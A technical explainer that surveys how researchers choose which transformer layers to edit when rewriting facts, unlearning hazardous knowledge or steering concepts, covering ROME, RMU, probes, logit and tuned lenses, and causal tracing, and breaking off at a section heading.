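# Choosing which layers of a transformer to edit when changing or removing a concept

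## What a layer is, what a concept representation is and what an edit changes

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models and many image generators, is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trained model may contain an outdated fact, or knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Training a new model on a corrected corpus would solve this, but few developers can afford to do so at the size of current models. They therefore edit the existing model, and must choose which layers to change. A poor choice can leave much of the unwanted material in place or damage unrelated abilities.

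### One token's path through the layers

Most language models are decoders, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good model puts most of its probability on "Seattle". The model first looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, this vector has 4,096 entries, according to *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025).

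The layers then add to that vector one after another. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, while the MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron, a small two-step network) works on each position by itself. If $x_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l$$

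where $a_l$ is the output of the attention part and $m_l$ that of the MLP part. Attention usually acts first, so the MLP reads a stream that already includes $a_l$. Both parts read a normalised copy, one rescaled to a standard size. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) turns the equation round and takes the difference $x_{l+1} - x_l$ as the layer's contribution. After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with $L$ layers and LN for the normalisation, the prediction is $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(x_L))$.

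Since layers only add to the residual stream, the final vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of every attention and MLP part. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers, in which information persists until a later layer deletes it. Layer 20 can therefore read what layer 5 wrote. Subtracting layer 5's output also changes what later layers add, because each computes its output from the altered stream. The stream also has limited space. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a lot of unrelated information has to share the same dimensions.

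### Directions and stored associations

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge". A concept can be as broad as refusal or as narrow as the location of one building. Most editing methods are based on two accounts of how a transformer encodes a concept.

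In the first picture, a concept is a direction in the space of activations, the vectors that the model computes as it runs. Let $v$ be a unit vector in that direction. The dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the stream $x$, and adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the stream makes the model behave as if the concept were more present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. The evidence is against its strong form, which says that all concepts work this way. Barez and colleagues list representations that no single direction captures. The weaker form, which says that some concepts work this way, has good support from simple classifiers that detect concepts in the stream and from experiments that change behaviour by adding one vector. Even then, a direction that switches refusal on and off may not be all of how the model represents refusal, which may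 involve several layers and components.

The second picture concerns weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the MLP as a store of keys and values. Its first matrix turns the residual stream into a pattern of neuron activations, the key, and its second matrix maps that key to an output, the value. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value adds properties such as being in Seattle.

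Either form can extend over many layers. A direction that one layer writes into the stream remains readable in higher layers, and other layers may strengthen it. For facts, Meng and colleagues propose that the MLPs of several middle layers each add part of the stored information about a subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the position where the answer must appear. They also conjecture that any one of those MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, it is partly a mistake to look for a single layer that holds a fact.

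### Four kinds of edit

The first kind rewrites a fact in the weights. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, does this in one MLP. Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random prefixes and averages the MLP's inner activations at the name's last token, which gives a key $k_*$. It then searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty if predictions after "The Space Needle is a" drift from what they were. Finally it changes the second matrix $W$ of the MLP:

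$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the error $v_* - Wk_*$. The formula ensures that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as that constraint allows.

Unlearning by training starts from examples instead of a single statement. The editor collects a forget set, text that carries the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, text on which the model should behave as before. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used biology papers as a forget set and Wikipedia text as a retain set for their method RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Training minimises

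$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h - h_{\text{frozen}}\|^2$$

where $h$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $h_{\text{frozen}}$ is the same activation in the untouched model, $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are settings. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a large meaningless vector, which later layers struggle to process. The second holds everything else in place.

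Projection removes a concept direction $v$ of length one by replacing $x$ with $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$, which leaves nothing along $v$ at that point in the network. An editor can do this while the model runs or build it into the weights. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, built it into the weights by training Zephyr-7B so that its activations on the forget set matched a projected version. With a direction for truthfulness, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity fell from 54.4% to 32.9%. With a random direction it fell only to 50.2%, as one would expect, since a random vector in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to any given concept. The edit with the truthfulness direction also lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthful answering from 55.0% to 40.0%, although the forget set was unrelated to that test.

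Steering changes the residual stream while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a medical chatbot that gives up correct advice when the patient objects. The editor writes pairs of texts, in which the speaker stands firm in one and gives in in the other, records the stream at a chosen layer on the last token of each text, and averages the differences to get a vector. As the model generates each token, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the stream at that layer. Steering takes little compute and is easy to undo, but a vector that works on the texts used to make it often works less well on related tasks.

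### The read layer, the loss layer and the update layer

In all four methods, "choosing a layer" can refer to three decisions, though papers often give a single layer number for all three. The read layer is where an editor detects the concept or extracts its direction. The loss layer is where a training objective measures whether the concept is gone. The update layers are those whose weights or run-time activations the editor changes.

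RMU can compute its loss at one layer and change the weights of several. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) applies it with the loss at layer 7 and changes the weights of layers 5, 6 and 7. Later layers can't affect layer 7's activations, so the loss gives them no gradient. Training could also change earlier layers, but Li and colleagues found that training the loss layer and the two before it was enough in practice, and this saves memory. Standard RMU has no read layer because its target direction is random. Dang and colleagues add one by replacing the random direction with a concept direction. They get this direction by training a probe (a small classifier) on activations at the layer used for unlearning, though they could have trained the probe at another layer.

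ROME reads the key at the layer it will edit and changes weights only there, but it chooses the new value by its effect on the model's final output, many layers later. Its designers picked the layer with causal tracing, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run to find which ones bring back the right answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that a layer that scores well on such a test is often not the best one to update.

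### Scoring removal and damage

Removal is how completely the edit eliminates the concept, and damage is how much it harms the rest of the model. For unlearning, the usual measure of removal is accuracy on questions about the forget set's subject. WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published alongside RMU, has 3,668 four-option questions on hazardous knowledge. The target is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy far below 25% would show that the model still has information about which answers are right, since it would be choosing them less often than chance.

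Accuracy on retained material measures damage. The test should use fresh questions on the retain set's subjects, but many papers instead use MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in 57 subjects. *EvoMU* (2026) still pairs it with WMDP. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and lowered MMLU accuracy only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Another method, SSD, left biology accuracy at 50.2% yet lowered MMLU accuracy to 40.7%. Neither score is very informative without the other. The MMLU average can also hide losses in individual subjects. RMU preserved accuracy in college biology but sharply reduced it in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what it was meant to remove.

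Perplexity gives a broader check on fluency. It measures how much ordinary text surprises the model. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A rise in perplexity after an edit is a sign of general damage, although a model can lose a specialised skill while its perplexity stays low. Some papers report the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

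In fact editing, Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful if the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures whether the old answer is still more probable than the new one for similar subjects that the edit should not affect. For example, after an edit that moves Paris out of France, the model should still place Marseille in France. Hase and colleagues use versions of these scores that range from 0 to 1 and reflect how much the probabilities change. Their rewrite score, for instance, is the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase.

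The choice of neighbours matters. Meng and colleagues found that an older benchmark, which tested edited models on unrelated facts drawn from a very large pool, barely registered the harm, since spillover is most likely on related subjects. Their own results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, are in percent:

| Method | Edit success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
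| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a cap on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The three methods have similar edit success rates. After plain fine-tuning, the model also gave the new answer for most neighbouring subjects. With the cap, it kept its answers for neighbouring subjects, but more than half of the rewordings still produced the old fact. Each method changed only one layer, so editing a single layer is not enough to limit what the edit affects.

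The central problem in choosing layers is that an edit can miss part of the concept or affect something else that uses the same layer. It can miss part of the concept because other layers hold it too, or because the edit has blocked only one route to it. Li and colleagues concede that RMU, which changes three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In one test of RMU in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), accuracy on the forgotten subject was 28.7% after unlearning, close to chance, and 54.6% after some retraining. The risk of affecting something else grows when the text to be forgotten resembles the text to be retained. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that forget and retain sets from the same field activate heavily shared regions of the model. Disturbing some components also degrades many unrelated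 abilities at once.

In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) found both failures, lost usefulness and incomplete forgetting, in one experiment. They used facts about invented authors, which let them compare each edited model with a reference model that had never seen those facts. When ROME replaced the answers with the word "dummy", the edited model passed the forgetting test, a statistical test of similarity to the reference model. But it scored 0.153 for remaining usefulness, against 0.614 for the reference. This comparison may be unfair, because ROME was designed to change one fact at a time. WISE, which keeps its changes in a separate side memory, scored 0.610 for usefulness but failed the forgetting test by a wide margin, largely because its edits did not take effect when the model generated text.

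## Finding the layers where a concept can be read

To find the layers where a concept can be read, researchers run the model on texts that do and do not involve the concept, save the residual stream after every layer, and score each layer on how easily the concept can be detected there. The four usual scores require different inputs and are often highest at different layers. Many researchers then edit the model at the layer with the highest score, assuming that a concept is easiest to change where it is easiest to detect. Recent experiments contradict this assumption for some models and concepts and support it for others.

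### Probes and separation scores

Most probes are linear. For each text in a labelled collection, the researcher takes one vector $x$ from the layer, either the residual stream at the last token or its average over all tokens. Training sets weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that the sign of $w \cdot x + b$ predicts the label. The researcher repeats this at every layer and measures each probe's accuracy on new texts. Accuracy peaks at the layer where a flat boundary best separates the classes, and $w$ can serve as the concept direction there.

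The best layer for reading a concept depends on both the concept and the model. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, trained probes at every layer of three speech recognition models, each with a 24-layer encoder. In Whisper-medium the best layers were 9 for the speaker's sex, 13 for age and 17 for accent. In HuBERT-large they were 12, 8 and 13.

The activation vectors may also need processing before a concept can be read from them. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tried to tell five emotions apart in the activations of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes in text, sound and images. Assigning each example to the nearest class average was only 24–40% accurate, because one or two directions with very large variation obscured the differences between emotions. After whitening, which makes the activations vary equally in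 every direction, the same method was more than 90% accurate.

High probe accuracy shows that a layer contains information about the concept, but not that later layers use it. Accuracy can also be too similar across layers to single one out. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) trained a probe at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, and accuracy exceeded 93% at every layer.

A separation score needs no training. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, uses 250 pairs of contrasting texts per concept and computes, at each layer $l$,

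$$S(l) = \frac{\|\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

where $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the average activations of the two classes and the denominator is the typical spread within a class. A peak marks the layer where the averages are furthest apart relative to that spread. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the curve for negation peaks at layer 13 and the curve for credibility at layer 45. The denominator counts spread in every direction, including directions that have nothing to do with the concept. Two layers with the same score can therefore differ in how well a probe would do.

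### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens skips the layers that remain. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the stream at an intermediate layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x_l) = W_U\,\text{LN}(x_l)$$

The input is a prompt with a known next token, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", and the output is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Billa rates each layer by how often the correct token scores highest. The rating peaks at the layer where the answer is most often in a form that the output matrix can use.

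Billa tested Gemma-2-2B on five kinds of prompt, including arithmetic, geography and word sequences. Logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 for all five and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. But a small neural network that corrected the residual stream before applying the same output matrix reached 91% accuracy on word sequences at layer 5. The information was therefore present at least a dozen layers before the logit lens could detect it.

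The logit lens is also unreliable in some models. It treats the remaining layers as though they added nothing, but different layers can represent the same feature differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in more than half the layers of BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently favoured some tokens over others, with a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model.

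The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l x_l + b_l)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It uses ordinary text without concept labels. The output is again a score for every token, and the best layer is the one from which the final answer is easiest to recover. Because the training target is the model's prediction rather than a human label, the correction is less likely to pick up information that the model ignores. In Gemma-2-2B, the correction raised accuracy on geography prompts at layer 22 from 26% to 70%.

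Both lenses work only for concepts that have characteristic words. Henry points out that credibility, refusal and moral valence have none, so only probes and separation scores are left for finding their layers.

### Several peaks and a turning direction

Henry's separation curves often have several peaks, so choosing only the layer with the highest separation treats a concept as if it appeared at one depth. A Concept Allocation Zone is the stretch of layers from one low point of the curve, over a peak, to the next low point, so the zones together cover the whole network. Across 35 models and seven concepts, Henry found an average of 2.20 zones per concept per model.

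The number of zones depends on how far a peak must rise above its surroundings to count. Henry sets the minimum at 0.5% of the curve's maximum, which gives ten zones for the seven concepts in GPT-2-XL. A minimum of 10% gives seven. Ablating the concept's direction at the smaller peaks usually had a measurable effect, so they are not necessarily noise.

A concept's direction tends to differ between peaks. Across 34 cases with more than one peak, the average cosine similarity between the shallow and the deep direction was between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept. Identical directions would give 1 and random ones about 0.02. Projecting out the deep peak's direction at the shallow peak would therefore leave much of the difference between the classes in place.

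The direction also rotates within a zone. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) compared the direction at a zone's first layer with the direction at its last, for 17 concepts in 29 models. The average cosine similarity was 0.285, while estimation error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.970. The direction is still rotating at the separation peak, so a vector taken there may fit poorly just a few layers later.

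As a remedy, Henry tested the direction at the "handoff layer", the first layer after the zone ends. This worked better than using the peak layer in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. But it worked better than using control layers at matched depth in only 263 of 493 (53.3%), which is close to chance. The advantage came from using later layers, and there is no good evidence that waiting for the direction to settle itself helps.

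An editor also can't safely copy the relative depths of concepts from one model to another. The first version of Henry's study reported that concepts form in a similar order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47. The second version, from August 2026, withdraws that result and gives a correlation of 0.05. A different rule for picking each concept's main zone raises the correlation to 0.43.

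### Is the best layer for reading the best layer for steering?

Wang and colleagues tested this in three omni-modal models, which handle text, sound and images in one residual stream. To steer towards joy, they subtracted the average activation on neutral examples from the average on joyful ones and removed the two main directions of variation. They added the resulting vector, scaled to 12% of the residual stream's norm, while the model wrote a reply. A separate classifier measured how much more joyful the text became, on a scale from 0 to 1.

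In Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, the probe did best at layer 27, the last. Steering there raised the joy score by 0.02, the same as steering with a random vector. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much, though the confidence interval for layer 18 in that test just includes zero. A larger sweep over all 28 layers supports this difference, with an effect of 0.19 at layer 18 and almost nothing in the last three layers. Steering at four layers at once raised the score by 0.55. Wang and colleagues emphasise the 26-fold gap between this result and the one at layer 27, which compares four layers with one.

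Bourrel and colleagues asked a similar question about speech. They took speakers whose words a model often got wrong, such as teenagers, and pushed the activations towards those of a group whose words it got right more often, such as people in their forties. They then counted word errors. The first three rows below are from Wang and colleagues and the last two are from Bourrel and colleagues.

| Model and concept | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering | Correlation across layers |
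|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, emotion | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o, emotion | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |
| Whisper, speaker's sex | 24 | 9 | 23 | 0.004 |
| HuBERT, teens or forties | 24 | 13 | 12 | 0.64 |

In HuBERT, the layer where the probe is most accurate is almost the same as the layer where steering works best, while in Whisper, probe accuracy doesn't help predict where to steer. The three omni-modal models fall in between. Their best layers for probing and steering are 7 to 10 apart, which met the threshold Wang and colleagues had set in advance for a dissociation. The correlations between probe accuracy and steering effect did not meet their other threshold, a value below 0.30. Probe accuracy therefore helps somewhat in predicting where steering works, but the layer where it peaks is a poor choice for steering.

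Wang and colleagues explain the Qwen result by the order of events inside the model. Combined over emotions, steering worked best at about layer 19. The probe reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, and a word for the target emotion first entered the logit lens's top 50 at layer 23. On this account, steering has to change the representation before the model converts it into a choice of words. They propose that the steering effect at layer $l$ is proportional to

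$$\max(0,\ \text{probe}(l) - \theta)\times\max(0,\ L_{\max} - l - \tau)$$

where the first factor requires the concept to be readable and the second requires enough layers to remain. With $\theta$ and $\tau$ fitted separately to each model, the formula puts the best layer at 20 in Qwen, which is exactly right, and at 16 in Phi-4, where the measured best was 15. This is weak support, because two adjustable numbers can easily reproduce one peak. In MiniCPM the prediction was nine layers off even so.

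MiniCPM also weakens the claim that the best steering layer always lies between 48% and 74% of the way through the network. Steering four of its layers at once had no reliable effect on joy, so its best single layer may be barely more effective than the others. That leaves two models as good evidence for the range.

Effects were small in the speech study too. No steering setting that Bourrel and colleagues re-tested cut word errors by as much as 0.7 percentage points, although the gap between teenagers and people in their forties was 9.9 points in HuBERT. A probe can also be a misleading test of success. When the team steered recordings of men towards those of women at layer 4 of Wav2Vec2, the third model, the share that the next layer's probe classed as female rose from 8% to 99.87%, but word errors rose slightly. By the final layer, that share was about 40% with or without steering, so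 later layers had undone the change.

Separation scores don't reliably show which layer to edit either. Henry predicted that ablating a concept would work best in the middle of its zone, but the data did not support this. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, ablation suppressed the concept about equally well at any layer after the zone, and it did the least damage in the late layers. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma. Henry measured how far ablation reduced the separation between classes, which is weak evidence of how it affects the model's behaviour.

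### Why readings aligned with the output may work better

Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile scores layers with the logit lens instead of a trained probe. Within a single concept, logit-lens accuracy correlated across layers with the effect of steering at 0.63 to 0.92. Billa also compared concepts, using 24 families of prompts that each had two possible answers. In five models, a family's highest logit-lens accuracy correlated with its strongest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Answers that name a continent, for example, were easy to read and to steer. For most concepts related to odd and even numbers, both scores were close to zero.

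The likely reason is that the logit lens and steering depend on the same output matrix. Write $C$ for the final normalisation followed by $W_U$. If $C$ is roughly linear, then adding a steering vector $d$ gives

$$C(x_l + d) \approx C(x_l) + C(d)$$

Steering towards "Paris" therefore works if $C(d)$ gives "Paris" a high score. A probe may find a direction that separates the classes perfectly but barely affects the output. This would explain why Billa's probe exceeded 93% accuracy in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B while steering there did nothing. Steering at the middle layer, the common default, also failed. Adding a "Paris" vector at layer 13 left the model's answers about London unchanged, but adding it at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris.

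In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of the five main kinds of prompt. For the fifth, geography, this method selected layer 25 instead of the best layer, 22, and lost almost all of the effect. The tuned lens selected the best layer for geography but did worse than the logit lens on the other four. Its learned correction helps show when an answer first becomes available, but the model doesn't use that correction.

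These correlations partly reflect depth, since logit-lens accuracy and steering effects both rise towards the output. Controlling for depth lowers the pooled correlation in Gemma-2-2B from 0.78 to 0.51. Many concept families also score near zero on both measures, which inflates the correlation across concepts. When these families are excluded, that correlation is about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in three other models.

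Billa found that steering works best close to the output, while Wang and colleagues found the last layers of Qwen useless. The results may differ because the two studies measure success differently. Billa measures the probability of a particular next token, which a vector added near the end can raise directly. Wang and colleagues measure the tone of a reply of up to 80 tokens, which no single token determines. The logit lens may therefore be a worse guide for a refusal or a writing style than Billa's correlations suggest, although a small test on refusal gave a high correlation.

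Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account that includes the layers the logit lens skips. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how a small change in a layer's activation alters the final token scores. Let $r$ be a vector with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. To a first approximation, adding a vector $v$ changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by

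$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\times\;\sigma_p(r)\;\times\;\text{Corr}_p(r,\,Jv)$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\text{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Shafran and Geva call the first factor capacity, which is how strongly the output reacts to movement along $v$. The second, responsiveness, is small when the concept's tokens are either very unlikely or almost certain already. The third, alignment, is whether the reaction favours those tokens over others.

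In measurements of 50 concepts in four models, low capacity cut the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. Capacity was concentrated in few directions, since for a given context the output was sensitive to an effective number of only 23 to 47, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. A probe's training objective does not keep it within these directions.

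Shafran and Geva therefore built "causal probes", which can use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for a concept at a given layer. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Steering scores, which combine how strongly the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is, improved by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Most of the gain was in early and middle layers. Poor steering at a layer can thus result from the probe's direction rather than the layer itself. A plain difference between class averages often steered about as well as a causal probe, so it is usually the simpler option. Wang and colleagues used such differences, so poor probe directions cannot explain the gap they found.

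### Choosing a layer for each input, or from the shape of the data

All these methods choose one layer per concept, but the best layer can vary between prompts. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, tested 13 behaviours with 1,000 two-choice questions each. They steered at several strengths and defined steerability as how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with strength. For a typical question, the best layer was 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40. Using the best layer for every question would have raised steerability by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model.

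Those figures are upper limits, because finding the best layer for a question requires trying every layer. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network on 40% of the questions to predict the layer from an embedding of the prompt. With a standard steering vector (the difference between class averages), steerability rose 19% in Llama, from 1.26 to 1.50, and 12% in Qwen, from 1.49 to 1.68. Both gains are well short of the upper limits. In Llama, the share of questions on which steering pushed the model in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85%. The predictor adds less than a second per prompt, but creating its training data requires trying steering at every layer.

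*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) scores layers without trial steering. It uses the pairs of contrasting examples that produce the steering vector. At each layer, it takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, which gives one point per pair. The layer's score is the length of the shortest network of straight lines connecting all the points, so a high score means that the differences vary a lot between examples. This score can rank layers in the opposite order to a separation score, because more variation within classes lengthens the network and makes the classes harder to tell apart.

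LayerNavigator, a method that predates TopoSteer, scores a layer by how well it separates the classes and how consistently the differences point the same way. In a comparison on six personality traits in five models, with one, two or three steered layers, TopoSteer reportedly had ten wins, one tie and four losses against it. The largest gains were in Qwen2.5-3B, where the average probability of the target answer was 71.8% with TopoSteer and 64.3% with LayerNavigator when one layer was steered, and 79.7% and 66.2% when three were. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two methods stayed within one percentage point of each other.

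However, those ten wins came from a variant that first rescales every difference to the same length. Nguyen and colleagues' main version keeps the lengths, and in their results it has seven wins, one tie and seven losses. This weakens the argument for the method, since they say that existing scores are flawed because they use only the directions of the differences and not how far they spread.

Trial steering still gives better results, but it takes longer. Nguyen and colleagues compared the main version of TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, which uses trial steering to learn which layers suit each prompt. W2S-Multi reached an average target-answer probability of 81.3% and took 15.9 minutes, while TopoSteer reached 78.9% and took 8.4 minutes.

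## Finding the layers that cause an answer, and whether editing them works best

A concept can be easy to read at a point in the network where it no longer affects the answer. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example using questions that require a model to first work out that Dallas is in Texas. A lens detects "Texas" at the word "Dallas" from layer 7, and replacing it there redirects the answer 92–98% of the time. In higher layers, "Texas" is just as readable at the last token of the prompt, but replacing it there almost never changes the answer.

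To find out which layers matter to an answer, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. The best-known fact-editing methods chose their layers using a form of patching called causal tracing. Since 2023, however, several experiments have cast doubt on whether the layers it identifies are the best ones to edit.

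### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as written and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The program saves the activations at every layer and token position.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
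3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but at one token position $t$ and one layer $l$ the program overwrites the activation with the saved clean one, $v_{t,l}$. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The tracing effect is the probability that the third run wins back:

$$\text{effect}(t,l) = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,l}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

where $o$ is the correct answer, $s_{\text{noise}}$ the noisy subject and $r$ the rest of the prompt. Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted probabilities gives a fraction. If restoring one activation raised "Seattle" to 0.47, it would have closed about half of the gap. Repeating the third run for every position and layer produces a grid of effects, and the layers with large values are the ones that tracing identifies.

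Restoring the state at a single position and layer usually has a much smaller effect than that. According to Anand's summary of the original experiments on GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, the most for any single position and layer.

Traces typically show two sites, and Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found both in all four of the models they studied most closely. One is at the last token of the subject in the early to middle layers, where most of the effect comes from the MLPs. The other is at the position of the answer in the upper layers, where attention dominates. An effect is expected at the second site because the model produces its prediction there. Fact editors have concentrated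 on the first site.

### How the restoration window blurs the location

A single MLP adds so little to the residual stream that restoring its output alone barely changes the prediction. Researchers therefore restore the outputs of several adjacent MLPs together, often five or ten, and assign the result to the middle layer. With a window of ten, a peak at layer 15 means only that some of the layers around 15 affect the prediction.

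The window can also shift the peak. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a window of ten centred on layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10, but one centred on layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5 because there are no layers below it. Restoring more layers gives a larger effect, so the window favours layer 5 over layers 1 to 4. When Hase and colleagues reduced the window, one cluster of peaks moved from layer 5 towards layer 1, and another from layer 24 towards layer 28.

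The layer where tracing peaks also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three prompts. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for a prompt beginning "You can find the Eiffel Tower", and at layer 20 for one calling it the most iconic structure in the city. The paper concludes that tracing may be unsuitable for choosing a single layer. The peak can also vary with the form of the knowledge. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), tracing on GPT-J peaked in layers 2–4 for the formula and verbal description of a rule, and in layers 13–15 for particular instances of it. Editing only one group of layers might leave the model with a new formula and old examples, so the method edits both.

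### ROME and the layers that tracing chose

ROME edits one MLP, which the user must choose. Meng and colleagues chose the layer using traces averaged over many facts, which led them to layer 6 in GPT-J and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. Their successor method, MEMIT, edits several adjacent layers. It computes the change needed at the last of these layers, then edits them in order, with each supplying an equal share of the change still missing.

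Meng and colleagues reasoned that if the MLPs at the traced site store the old fact, an editor should replace it there. They tested this by applying ROME at other layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over to reworded prompts best at layer 18. They took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

That argument has two weaknesses. First, the traces and the edits were both averaged over many facts, so their match does not show that the best layer to edit for a given fact is the one where that fact's trace peaks. Second, ROME's formula does not require that the matrix it edits held the old fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out that ROME can treat any linear transformation as a memory of keys and values, and applies ROME to several such transformations in Mamba,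 a language model that is not a transformer. A successful edit could therefore mean that ROME wrote a new association into a layer that never stored the original.

Researchers still use traces to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B because, in its traces, blocking the MLPs did more harm relative to blocking attention in those layers than in others.

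### Comparing tracing and editing one fact at a time

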